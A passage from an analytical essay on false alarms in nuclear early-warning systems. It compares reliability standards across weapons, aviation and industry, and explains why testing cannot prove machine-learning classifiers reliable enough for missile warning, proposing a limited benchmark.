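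The case for tolerating more false alarms is strongest when the response does little harm and can be reversed. Soldiers who take shelter from a missile that doesn't exist lose a few minutes. Bombers need early warning to get off the ground, and Marsh gives flight times of only 4 to 15 minutes for Soviet submarine missiles aimed at bomber bases and command centres. Waiting for near-certainty before issuing a warning could make it too late to save the bombers, and perhaps the president.

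The case for tolerating more missed attacks depends on whether a country can still retaliate after being hit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that the option of rapid launch raises the risk of a mistaken attack without appreciably improving security. If that is right, a missed warning is far less harmful than a mistaken launch. Podvig describes a Soviet strategy based on a similar judgement. A high-level commission in the late 1960s recommended absorbing an attack and then retaliating. Under the procedures that followed, leaders who received a warning could send a preliminary command that made a launch possible, but the General Staff would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. According to an estimate in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could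 still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

That strategy required hardened silos and backup command posts, and a country without them would have more to fear from a missed attack. Russia's 2020 doctrine also allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies, although Podvig thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same.

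Both cases can be right, because they concern different decisions. A state can set a low threshold for calling a conference or protecting its crews, and a much higher one for asking the president whether to launch. If a single alert triggered both, it would either come too late to protect the crews or be too unreliable to justify asking the president.

### Published estimates of accidental nuclear war

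Marsh tried to calculate how long the United States could expect to go without an accidental launch under two policies. Launch on warning allows a launch when only one kind of sensor reports missiles. Launch under attack, which she defines narrowly, requires reports from both infrared and radar sensors.

NORAD had held six threat assessment conferences in the period Marsh studied, which she took as one serious false alarm a year. Under launch on warning, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year if the president chose to act on a low-confidence report. Under launch under attack, two false alarms would have to overlap long enough for the president to order a launch. Marsh calculated that the second would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. She put the probability of this at about 0.00005, which makes the expected wait at least 19,467 years.

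That is about twice as long as the 9,100 years in the illustrative target, so two sensors could in theory meet it if their errors were independent. If a shared fault made one infrared false alarm in a hundred appear on radar too, the wait would fall to about 100 years. Marsh's figures also show that NORAD's equal weighting was wrong, because confirmation by an independent sensor multiplies the odds of a real attack by about 19,000, while the crisis in the earlier example multiplies them by 120.

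In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data and assumed launch on warning. They concluded that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. This is not an annual chance of war, and according to Barrett and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur.

Their approach compares the time needed to resolve a false alarm with the time available for a decision. The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett and colleagues (2013) adopts their decision times, and its central estimate is that officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve a false alarm. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). With the appendix's most likely decision times for the United States under launch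 on warning, about 0.3 per cent of false alarms would still be unresolved after the 20 minutes available for an ICBM attack, and about 40 per cent after the 3.25 minutes available for a submarine attack.

Marsh had already objected that an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if officers took too long to resolve an alarm. There were 43 such conferences in 1977 and 255 in 1983. She attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, none of which meant that war was closer. Her objection is strong because most of these conferences never looked like an attack to the officers in them.

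Barrett and colleagues built the most complete public model. It is a fault tree, which maps the events that must combine to produce a failure. They ran it 10,000 times, drawing the inputs from ranges of values.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | The Cuban missile crisis as one crisis in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
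| Conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD data, 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | NORAD data, 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance that a leader launches on a false alarm in a crisis | 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No historical case |
| The same chance in calm times | 0 to 100%, averaging one third | The Norwegian rocket of 1995 |

The model's mean estimate of the chance of a US or Russian launch caused by a false alarm is 2 per cent a year. The median is 0.9 per cent, and the 90 per cent range is 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never launch on a warning outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent, with a range of 0.001 to 5 per cent.

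The difference between the two means implies that crises account for about half of the risk, even though with these inputs the two countries would spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in crisis. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

The estimates for leaders' behaviour are the weakest part of the model. The one-third average comes from a formula for events that have never happened, applied to the single case of Yeltsin in 1995, so it contains almost no information about what a president would do. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, and that the model may still underestimate the total because it leaves out many kinds of failure. Their check against history is also weak, because 37 years without such a war are evidence against an annual probability above about 8 per cent but can't distinguish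 2 per cent from 0.02 per cent.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed that the other had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. Reducing false alarms by a given proportion would lower the risk by a smaller proportion, partly because, in the model, each past alarm that officers stopped counts as evidence that they would stop the next one, and there would be fewer such alarms.

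### Setting a limit without the base rate

Nobody knows the rate of nuclear attack, so a critic could call the calculation worthless. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, writes that the annual probability of nuclear war is unknown and that estimates vary widely. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 historical incidents but declined to derive a probability from them, because people disagree about how close each came to war.

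In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman defends estimating the risk of catastrophes that have not yet happened from the sequences of events that could lead to them. Barrett and colleagues report his own estimate that nuclear deterrence between the United States and Russia fails at a rate of about 1 per cent a year from all causes. Even if it were accurate, this figure could not be used as *a* in the formula, because it includes wars started by false alarms, and *a* should count only attacks that an adversary would launch anyway.

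The objection is right about credibility. Each tenfold change in the assumed attack rate changes the required false-alarm rate tenfold, so the 9,100 years can't be read as a finding. But a state can set a limit on false alarms without knowing the attack rate, by starting from the risk of a mistaken launch it will accept. The rate of mistaken launches is the false-alarm rate, f, multiplied by the chance that a leader launches in response to a false alarm. If a state will accept no more than one mistaken launch in 100,000 years, and assumes its leader would launch half the time, it can have no more than one false alarm in 50,000 years. If it makes no assumption about the leader, it has to allow for a launch after every false alarm, and the limit is one in 100,000 years.

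According to Podvig, designers of the Soviet command system required the probability of an unauthorised launch to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That requirement did not cover false warnings, but it is a precedent for setting a limit without estimating how likely the enemy is to attack.

A limit on false alarms has to come with a minimum detection rate, because a system that never reported anything would meet the limit. Both requirements also have to hold during a crisis. A system could meet a limit on its yearly average and still fail in the few weeks when a leader was most likely to believe its warnings.

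## Reliability standards already in use

The US military has numerical standards for how often a warhead may go off by accident and how reliably an aircraft must be able to reach a missile silo by radio. The released text of SI 534-16, STRATCOM's 2011 instruction on missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions, contains no similar standard for false warnings, though the military may still have one. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained SI 534-16 and SI 526-01, an instruction on weapons testing, under the Freedom of Information Act. Its director, Peter Hayes, published analyses of both in 2026.

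### What the warning instruction requires

SI 534-16 requires strategic missile warning to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Space Operations Command (2022) used nearly the same words in a later directive to the squadrons that run the sensors. These requirements are hard to test because an inspector can't fail a system for ambiguity without knowing how much the rules allow. Hayes also considers them unrealistic, since real information is normally degraded.

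The instruction is more precise about errors. Its rules for theatre warning, which covers shorter-range missiles fired at forces abroad, name four.

| Error | Meaning |
|---|---|
| False report | Operators report a missile event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release |
| Mission failure | An event meets the criteria, but no operator releases a report |
| Double release | One site reports a single missile under two track numbers |
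| Mistyping | The final report puts the event in the wrong category |

AI software could cause any of these. For instance, a program that failed to match two sightings of the same missile could make one missile look like two. A state could apply the four categories to AI unchanged, but it would have to add a limit for each because the released text doesn't include them.

STRATCOM also classifies events by type. A "missile threat" is any missile event that could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or US forces, interests and allies. Domestic and cooperative launches have separate types, including one for research rockets like the one that alarmed Russia in 1995. NORAD's commander then assesses whether North America is under attack. Commanders must assess every nuclear explosion separately, even if they have assessed an earlier one as "YES". Hayes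 quotes only this value from the assessment scale, so it is unclear how sure a commander must be before choosing it.

Most of the timing rules are not public. Theatre warning sites must immediately report a change in their capability that lasts, or is likely to last, more than two minutes. STRATCOM judges the sites' performance by ten measures, all redacted. Hayes suggests that these include the delay before a report arrives, the time needed to confirm a launch with a second kind of sensor, and the warning time left before impact.

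Infrared and radar systems are publicly graded on coverage. A system is green if it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area, yellow from 25 to 74.9 per cent, and red below that. Two green systems can still provide less than 75 per cent coverage for dual phenomenology, which requires both to cover the same area. If each covers 75 per cent, they might overlap on only 50 per cent, leaving half the area without a second sensor to check the first.

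In peacetime, the theatre rules require an operator to take two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. This saves time when missiles can arrive within minutes, but it makes an accidental report more likely when people are most inclined to believe it.

### What the weapon-testing instruction measures

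Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines USSTRATCOM's June 2020 testing instruction, *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting*, most of which remains classified. His abstract mistakenly gives the testing instruction the title of the warning instruction.

The instruction includes a measure of command and control reliability, defined as the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything necessary to commit a weapon within the required time. That time is measured from the transmission of the order to the release of the weapon, and includes decoding, authentication and unlocking. The Air Force and Navy choose their own methods of calculation, subject to STRATCOM's approval, so their results, which are secret, are hard to compare.

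STRATCOM uses this figure to find weaknesses but leaves it out of its estimate of whether a weapon will work. In an example Hayes gives with invented numbers, a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew receives and acts on an order 85 per cent of the time. The chance that both succeed is 76.5 per cent, but the estimate for the weapon remains 90 per cent.

The public percentage standards are for the radio link between missile silos and aircraft carrying the Airborne Launch Control System, which can send launch commands if the underground control centres fail. Crews test the link in exercises called Giant Ball, and the Air Force reports the connection rate over the previous twelve months. A rate of 99 per cent is satisfactory and a rate below 96 per cent is unacceptable, with other grades in between.

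All of these figures measure whether weapons would fire when ordered, not whether the warning behind the order was true. They cover the "always" half of the "always/never" rule. If a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm, a force with higher scores would be more likely to carry it out.

The testing method is more useful for AI than the percentages. STRATCOM asks for initial tests that estimate reliability to a stated precision, followed by enough tests each year to detect a given decline at a stated level of confidence. Testers must record the reason for each failure, in enough detail for a reader to reproduce the calculated reliability. If they can't run enough tests, they must request a waiver that states the risk and the smallest decline they could still detect. Annual tests would suit machine learning models, whose accuracy can fall as sensors age and adversaries change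 their missiles.

### Warheads, aircraft and industrial controls

American warheads have had numerical safety limits since 1968. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, or one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash. Designers cannot test enough warheads to confirm such low probabilities, so they rely on physical features, such as parts that fail in a fire before the heat can disable the safety switches.

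Aviation regulators limit the probability of each kind of catastrophic system failure on an airliner to about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived the figure from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators therefore set a limit of one in ten million per flight hour for all systems together, then divided it among the hundred or so catastrophic failures they assumed an aircraft could have. They also prohibit any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable.

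IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. Each level sets a limit on dangerous failures per hour for equipment that works continuously, or on failures per demand for equipment that seldom has to act, such as an emergency shutdown valve.

The table converts the limits to common units, assuming that a warhead serves for 30 years and that a country has 4,000 of them. The illustrative target is the one derived earlier, at which 90 per cent of alarms would be real if attacks came once in a thousand years.

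| Limit or example | Failures per hour | Equivalent to one in |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental detonation, one warhead | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 30 billion years |
| Accidental detonation, 4,000 warheads | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.5 million years |
| One kind of catastrophic aircraft failure | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years of flying |
| IEC 61508 level 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| IEC 61508 level 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
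| Illustrative target for false warnings | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9,100 years |
| IEC 61508 level 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| One false alarm in ten years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 years |

The target is about 1.3 in 100 million per hour, at the strict end of level 3. Industry already builds equipment to that level, so the target is not absurd. A system with one serious false alarm in ten years would fall just short of level 1.

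However, the target covers false warnings from every cause, including faulty chips, stray test data and sunlight on clouds. If a state divided the target as aviation regulators divided theirs and allowed AI a tenth of the total, the AI could cause at most one false warning in 91,000 years, which is level 4.

The warhead limit is far stricter. Even if a leader launched on only half of all false warnings, a system that just met the target would lead to mistaken launches about 400 times as often as the assumed stockpile could have accidental detonations. A mistaken launch would also probably kill many more people. Part of the gap has a practical reason, since a stricter limit on false warnings tends to mean more missed attacks, while a safer warhead need not be much less likely to work. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that the illustrative target is too strict.

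The other IEC scale applies to missed attacks, because the system has to report an attack only if one comes. Level 1 allows equipment to fail between one in a hundred and one in ten of the times it is needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The detector in the earlier example missed 1 per cent of attacks, so it is on the boundary between levels 1 and 2. The same system would therefore need a much higher level for false warnings than for missed attacks.

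IEC 61508 limits only dangerous failures. It doesn't count unnecessary shutdowns, which in most factories are expensive but safe. In nuclear warning, however, a false alarm may be more dangerous than a missed attack. A vendor with a "level 3" certificate might have shown only that its software rarely misses a missile, not that it rarely raises false alarms.

### How safety standards treat machine learning

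Engineers who build conventional safety software write down what it must do, then trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They can't do this with a trained model, whose behaviour comes from its training data. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

Two newer documents, both from 2024, deal with machine learning directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, sorts AI by whether existing safety standards can cover it, extra measures could fill the gaps, or no known measures would be enough. It also considers how the AI is used, including whether it can make decisions automatically, so Northrop Grumman's false-track software would raise more concern if it deleted tracks than if it labelled them for a crew. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and asks developers for a structured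 safety argument. Neither gives a failure rate that a developer could claim for a neural network.

Civil nuclear regulators have been blunter, with the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission writing in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". The paper is not formal guidance, but more recent work supports it. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software. Adelard's earlier review for ONR, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), found that the regulator's safety principles were sound but that its guidance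 needed interpretation for machine learning. These three documents come from a small, overlapping group of specialists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

The regulators do not conclude that AI must be banned. Adelard recommends justifying the whole system around the AI by showing that an AI failure would do no harm or that something else would prevent the harm. British law requires operators to reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable, so AI could be acceptable if it removed more risk than it added. In nuclear warning, AI might help by leaving crews with fewer stray tracks to dismiss.

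This approach relies on the other safeguards, which would have to be very reliable to meet the illustrative target. If AI software produced one false attack report a year, the radars and crews could let through only one such report in 9,100, which is level 3 on the IEC scale for failures per demand. If it produced ten a year, they could let through only one in 91,000, which is level 4. These figures assume that whatever caused the AI's errors would not also cause errors by the radars or crews.

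The approach works less well for missed attacks, because a crew can't check a track that software has deleted. A state following the civil approach would therefore keep rejected tracks visible or send the raw data to a separate display.

The three regulators sort AI by how much autonomy it has and how serious its failure would be. When failure would be serious, they also consider whether people can verify the system's output before acting on it. If verification may take too long, the regulators require the system either to work properly or to have more robust equipment that can contain its failures. This requirement could apply to software that classifies a missile track in two minutes, even if a person makes the final decision. People could have time to verify the output of software that helps analysts assess an adversary's intentions over several days.

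Several other civil practices could carry over. The regulators favour the simplest technology that will do the job. In the Norwegian rocket case, that would have been a list of announced launches. They also suggest using conventional software to limit what an AI component can output. For example, a state could block a classifier from issuing an attack warning and let it only trigger a human review.

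Retraining would need its own rule, because the test results for one version of a model would not be enough to approve the next. Adelard warns that changing a model's training data can alter its behaviour unpredictably, even in cases unrelated to the change. Each time Northrop Grumman added a new foreign weapon to its software's training data, the update could introduce errors on missiles that the previous version recognised.

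The civil model only partly applies to warning systems. Operators can usually make a reactor safer by shutting it down, so designers can bias doubtful decisions towards shutdown. A warning system has no equivalent safe default that every state would accept, because the danger of withholding a doubtful warning depends on whether a country's forces could survive an attack.

### Whether one number can describe a command system

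Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary, argued in 1987 that nobody could usefully reduce the reliability of a nuclear command system to one number. As Hayes summarises his reasoning, engineers can test many copies of a weapon and count the failures. But to calculate whether an order would get through during a nuclear war, they would have to estimate which command posts would survive, how radio waves would travel through a disturbed atmosphere, and how well each link would resist jamming. The combined uncertainty would be so large that a single probability would mean little.

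The probability would also change from minute to minute as aircraft flew out of radio range and generators ran out of fuel. Peacetime tests could not determine it, because crews in a war would improvise in ways that procedures discourage.

Hayes believes that Carter's argument undermines the precise grades in SI 526-01, and that such figures may make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. The first point is persuasive, since a radio link that works 99 per cent of the time in exercises might not work after a nuclear explosion. The second is conjecture, because Hayes cites no leader whom these figures influenced. But he does show that a good record may not reveal why a system works. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months, and that he couldn't effectively explain why.

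The best reply to Carter is that false warnings are a different problem from getting orders through in a nuclear war. A false warning comes when the reported attack is not happening, so in most cases no explosions have destroyed the command posts or disturbed the radio links. Officers can count such warnings, as NORAD did in 1979 and 1980. A state could also set separate limits for false warnings and missed attacks, for calm periods and crises, and for when all its sensors are working and when only some are. It could add rules that don't depend on probability, like aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

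Carter's objection remains strong for missed attacks, because an adversary might jam or destroy the sensors first. It also applies to false warnings in a crisis, when warning centres may work under different rules. Counts from calm years can't show how often a system would give false warnings under those rules. A state could still reject a system that exceeds a numerical limit on false warnings in calm conditions, but meeting that limit would not be enough to approve the system for a crisis.

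## What testing can and cannot prove

The obvious way to show that a warning system meets a limit on false warnings is to run it and count them. Suppose it produces them at a steady average rate of f per year. The chance that it produces none in T years is then e^(−fT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below f, a tester needs a clean record so long that a system with a rate of f would have only a 5 per cent chance of achieving it:

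e^(−fT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / f, or about 3/f

For the illustrative target of 0.00011 false warnings a year, T, the testing time needed if no false warnings occur, is about 27,000 years. If one occurs, the tester needs about 43,000 years. The record since the Thule radar opened in 1960 is far from perfect, but even a perfect one would show only that false warnings occur less than once every 22 years on average.

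The 95 per cent is a measure of how hard the test was to pass. It is not the probability that the system is good enough, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

### Counting events instead of years

Testers can shorten the wait by feeding the software recorded or simulated events one after another. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 events a year could plausibly be confused with an attack. Covering 27,000 years would then take about 13.6 million independent events, and the software must not report any of them as an attack. If testers used all 78,000 candidate tracks that American crews see in a year, they would need about 2.1 billion tracks.

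The hard part is finding 13.6 million events that are realistic, correctly labelled and independent of one another. At a tenth of a second per event, a computer could process them in 16 days. If the events came in batches of 100 near-copies, and the software always got a whole batch right or wrong, they would provide only as much evidence as 136,000 independent events. A test with no false warnings would then show a rate below one false warning in 91 years, instead of one in 9,100.

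Missed launches are much easier to test for, because the requirement is looser. To show with 95 per cent confidence that software detects at least 99 per cent of launches, a tester needs 299 launches without a miss. The Space Force's figures imply five or six real events a month, so four or five years of records would be enough. The published evidence for Northrop Grumman's false-track software falls short. If its proof-of-concept study contained about 83 real events and the software kept them all, it could still be discarding as many as one real missile in 28. Even a test on 299 ordinary launches would not show how the software would handle a mass attack.

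### The results of 1993

The difficulty of proving reliability by testing predates machine learning. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

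The two NASA researchers allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, partly because someone must also establish the right answer to every test. A warning system comes closer to qualifying than a flight-control computer, since events that could be mistaken for an attack are fairly rare, but the right answers are hard to establish.

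Developers can also fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward. When Butler and Finelli did this with data from a small experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the billion-to-one target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because frequent faults appear early and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Most software can tolerate such faults, but a single one that leads to a false warning would put a system over a limit of one false warning in 9,100 years.

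A more promising idea is to combine several imperfect channels. Suppose three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, run once a second, and vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as about one in 100 if they don't. They also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions of a program a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

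The reliability of dual phenomenology depends on how often both sensors are wrong about the same event. If infrared and radar each gave one serious false alarm a year, testers could measure both rates within a decade or so, but directly confirming that both are wrong about the same event less than once in 9,100 years would again take 27,000 years. Marsh's estimate for her two-sensor rule assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, which no feasible test can confirm.

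There is better reason to expect independent failures from two sensors that detect different physical signals than from three programs written to the same specification. That reason weakens when software interprets the data from both sensors. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are hard for every version of a program, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Two classifiers trained by the same contractor on overlapping records would probably misclassify the same unusual events.

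### What earlier evidence can add, and what it costs

Nobody approves a system on test results alone. Engineers also know how they designed it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge, called the prior, with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with no prior knowledge of a system. After the system has run for a period t₀ without failure, this observer should put its chance of surviving a further period t at t₀/(t₀ + t). Ten years without failure therefore give a 50 per cent chance of ten more, and about a 1 per cent chance of another thousand. An observer can be more confident only by starting out more confident, and that initial belief needs evidence too. A contractor's record provides little. By a similar formula, if all eight of its earlier systems had met the requirement, the chance that the ninth would is 90 per cent.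 But if the requirement is one false warning in 9,100 years, nobody could know that the first eight had met it.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a more cautious method for self-driving cars. An assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 90 per cent sure that a car meets a certain engineering goal, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits it. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. Under the new method, an assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million, while one who was 10 per cent sure would need 476 million.

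The same formula works for false warnings.

| Belief before testing | Years without a false warning needed to show fewer than one in 9,100 years |
|---|---|
| None used (standard calculation) | 27,000 |
| 90% sure that the rate is below one in 910,000 years | 6,900 |
| 10% sure that the rate is below one in 910,000 years | 47,000 |

Strong prior evidence reduces the required testing by three-quarters, but that still leaves 6,900 years. Even this reduction requires the assessor to be nearly sure, before testing starts, of a much stronger claim than the one being tested. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence might come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional means. In a warning system, one such subsystem could be a fixed rule that blocks any attack report without radar confirmation. The assessor's confidence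 would then come mainly from the rule, with little contribution from the neural network.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes missile early warning as relying on rule-based programs, with human operators checking the results. Replacing those readable rules with a trained model would make the case for the system's reliability depend more on testing, in an area where testing is weakest.

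An assumption that looks harmless can greatly reduce the amount of testing that seems necessary. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares two assessors of software that acts only on demand. Both want about 99 per cent confidence that it will handle the next 46 demands. The first assumes that every possible failure rate is equally likely and needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. The second holds the same beliefs about three broad ranges of failure rate but assumes nothing about how likely the rates within each range are, and needs 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the first assessor's assumption about the rates within each range, which has no evidence behind it. When an assessor's prior beliefs are only partly specified, a single failure can mean that no amount of later success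 is enough to reach the required confidence.

All these calculations treat the tests as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and shows that, when the prior evidence is weak, a growing run of successes can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence. One explanation is that a very long run without failures may suggest that the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

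According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the standard's strictest level, although another part recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### Why the data are poor

No sensor has ever recorded a mass nuclear attack. Sensors have recorded test launches, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars, mostly one or a few at a time. Many of these launches came from familiar sites, and a salvo fired in one evening from one site provides much less evidence than the same number of missiles fired over several years. Hayes quotes STRATCOM's requirement that the weapons chosen for testing should, over time, form a true random sample of the deployed force, but nobody can draw such a sample of nuclear attacks.

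Serious false alarms are also scarce, so testers have few real cases to work with. The five best-known cases each had a different immediate trigger, so the next may well have a new one.

Simulation can supply millions of scenes, but not causes that its makers haven't thought of. If the engineers who built the Thule radar had written a simulator in 1959, they would presumably have left out the Moon, because they had failed to allow for it in the radar itself. A classifier could have passed every test on that simulator and then failed in use within days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made far longer tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that decides which answers are right could be trusted.

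Testers can reduce this problem but not remove it. One team could build the simulator and another the classifier, without sharing notes. They could also train a separate program to tell simulated launches from real ones. If that program succeeds easily, the simulation has left something out, and a classifier may be relying on the difference. This check requires recordings of real launches of the same kind, so it can't validate a simulated mass attack.

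### A benchmark that would still be informative

A test that can't prove a system meets the reliability target can still reveal a bad system and support a narrower use. In the eight-part proposal below, "held-out" data is data that the developers have never used in training.

| Part | What it measures | What a pass would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out real launches | The share of ordinary launches that the software misses | Labelling tracks for crews, with rejected tracks still on the screen |
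| Held-out natural events | False reports from known natural causes | Sorting tracks by urgency |
| Replays of historical false alarms | Whether known failures could recur | Nothing new, though a failure should block approval |
| Seeded sensor faults | Behaviour when data are corrupt or missing | Continued use during those particular faults |
| Unfamiliar missile types | Whether the software refers strange launches to the crew | Use against an adversary that is changing its missiles, with crews reviewing doubtful tracks |
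| Stated-confidence scoring | Whether confidence matches accuracy | Showing crews a confidence figure, up to a tested maximum |
| Months of parallel operation | Performance on live data and equipment | A supervised trial in which crews see the output |
| Full retesting after each update | Whether the update has caused new errors | Replacing the approved version |

Testers should hold out real launches by whole site, year and test campaign. If they picked tracks at random, one missile from a salvo might end up in the training data and a nearly identical one in the test. Raising the standard from 99 to 99.9 per cent detection would require about 3,000 launches without a miss, or some 45 years of records, so tests on real launches can establish a detection rate of about 99 per cent at most.

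Natural events are more plentiful. If the software processed 30,000 independent examples, such as sunlit cloud, meteors and fires, without one false attack report, its error rate would be below one in 10,000. At 500 confusable events a year, that allows up to one false report in 20 years. That rate is low enough for sorting a crew's work but about 450 times too high for the illustrative target.

When a test replays a past false alarm, "no attack" is not always a complete answer. In the Norwegian case, the software should identify a ballistic rocket and match it to an announced launch. In the 1979 case, the data looked convincingly like a mass attack, so the system should detect that no sensor had produced them. A classifier can't do this without access to the source of each message, so the test should cover the whole system. Engineers would have to reconstruct most of these alarms for modern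 sensors. Developers will also know the cases in advance and prepare for them, so a pass is only weak evidence of reliability.

Testers seed faults by deliberately corrupting the inputs. They might make a clock drift, hold a detector at full brightness, send a message twice, silence a feed, or remove the label from test data. The software should respond by lowering its confidence or abstaining, which means passing the event to another process without classifying it. Silent feeds matter especially because, according to Blair, NORAD was once prepared to treat an unexplained outage in a crisis as a sign of attack. Testers can't cover every combination of faults. NORAD's Pathfinder program, which Mishra and Reiner describe, combines data from more than 300 sensors. Even with only one kind of fault per sensor, there are about 45,000 pairs of sensors that could fail together.

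Testers can imitate a new weapon by removing one family of missiles from the training data and then testing the software on that family. The dangerous response is to confidently reject the missiles as false tracks. Testers can repeat this for each family, and the worst result is more informative than the average. An adversary's secret weapon may still differ from anything in the archive. Testers have to measure how far detectors' accuracy falls on unfamiliar data, and the results from other fields are not encouraging.

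Confidence scores need a scoring rule that heavily penalises misplaced certainty. The common Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Software that was wrong after claiming 99 per cent certainty would score 0.98, and software that was wrong after claiming 99.9999 per cent would score only slightly worse, at almost exactly 1. A logarithmic score would give penalties of about 4.6 and 13.8. It also gives an infinite penalty for being wrong at 100 per cent, so developers would have good reason never to let the software claim certainty. Checking that statements made with 99.9 per cent confidence are right 99.9 per cent of the time takes about 3,000 such statements without an error. It would be sensible to cap the displayed figure at the highest level that testers could check.

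### Running in parallel, without authority

In a parallel trial, the software receives live data while the existing system remains in use. Engineers record the software's output, but crews don't see it and it can't trigger anything. Such a trial is almost useless for proving that false attack reports are rare, because six months without one would show only that they occur fewer than six times a year.

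The trial would show how the software handles real operating conditions. In six months, the software would encounter some 39,000 candidate tracks in their natural proportions, including around 33 real events, along with the late messages, maintenance outages and mislabelled data that cleaned-up archives leave out. The trial should include the equipment that formats and forwards the output, ending at a dummy terminal, because the false alarms of June 1980 arose in such equipment. It should also last at least a year, because the angle at which sunlight strikes clouds changes with the seasons, and the Soviet alarm of 1983 came three days after the autumn equinox.

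When the software and the crew disagree, neither should count as right by default. A separate panel could settle the case later, using information that wasn't available at the time. This kind of trial can't measure how crews would behave when using the software. Measuring that would take a separate experiment.

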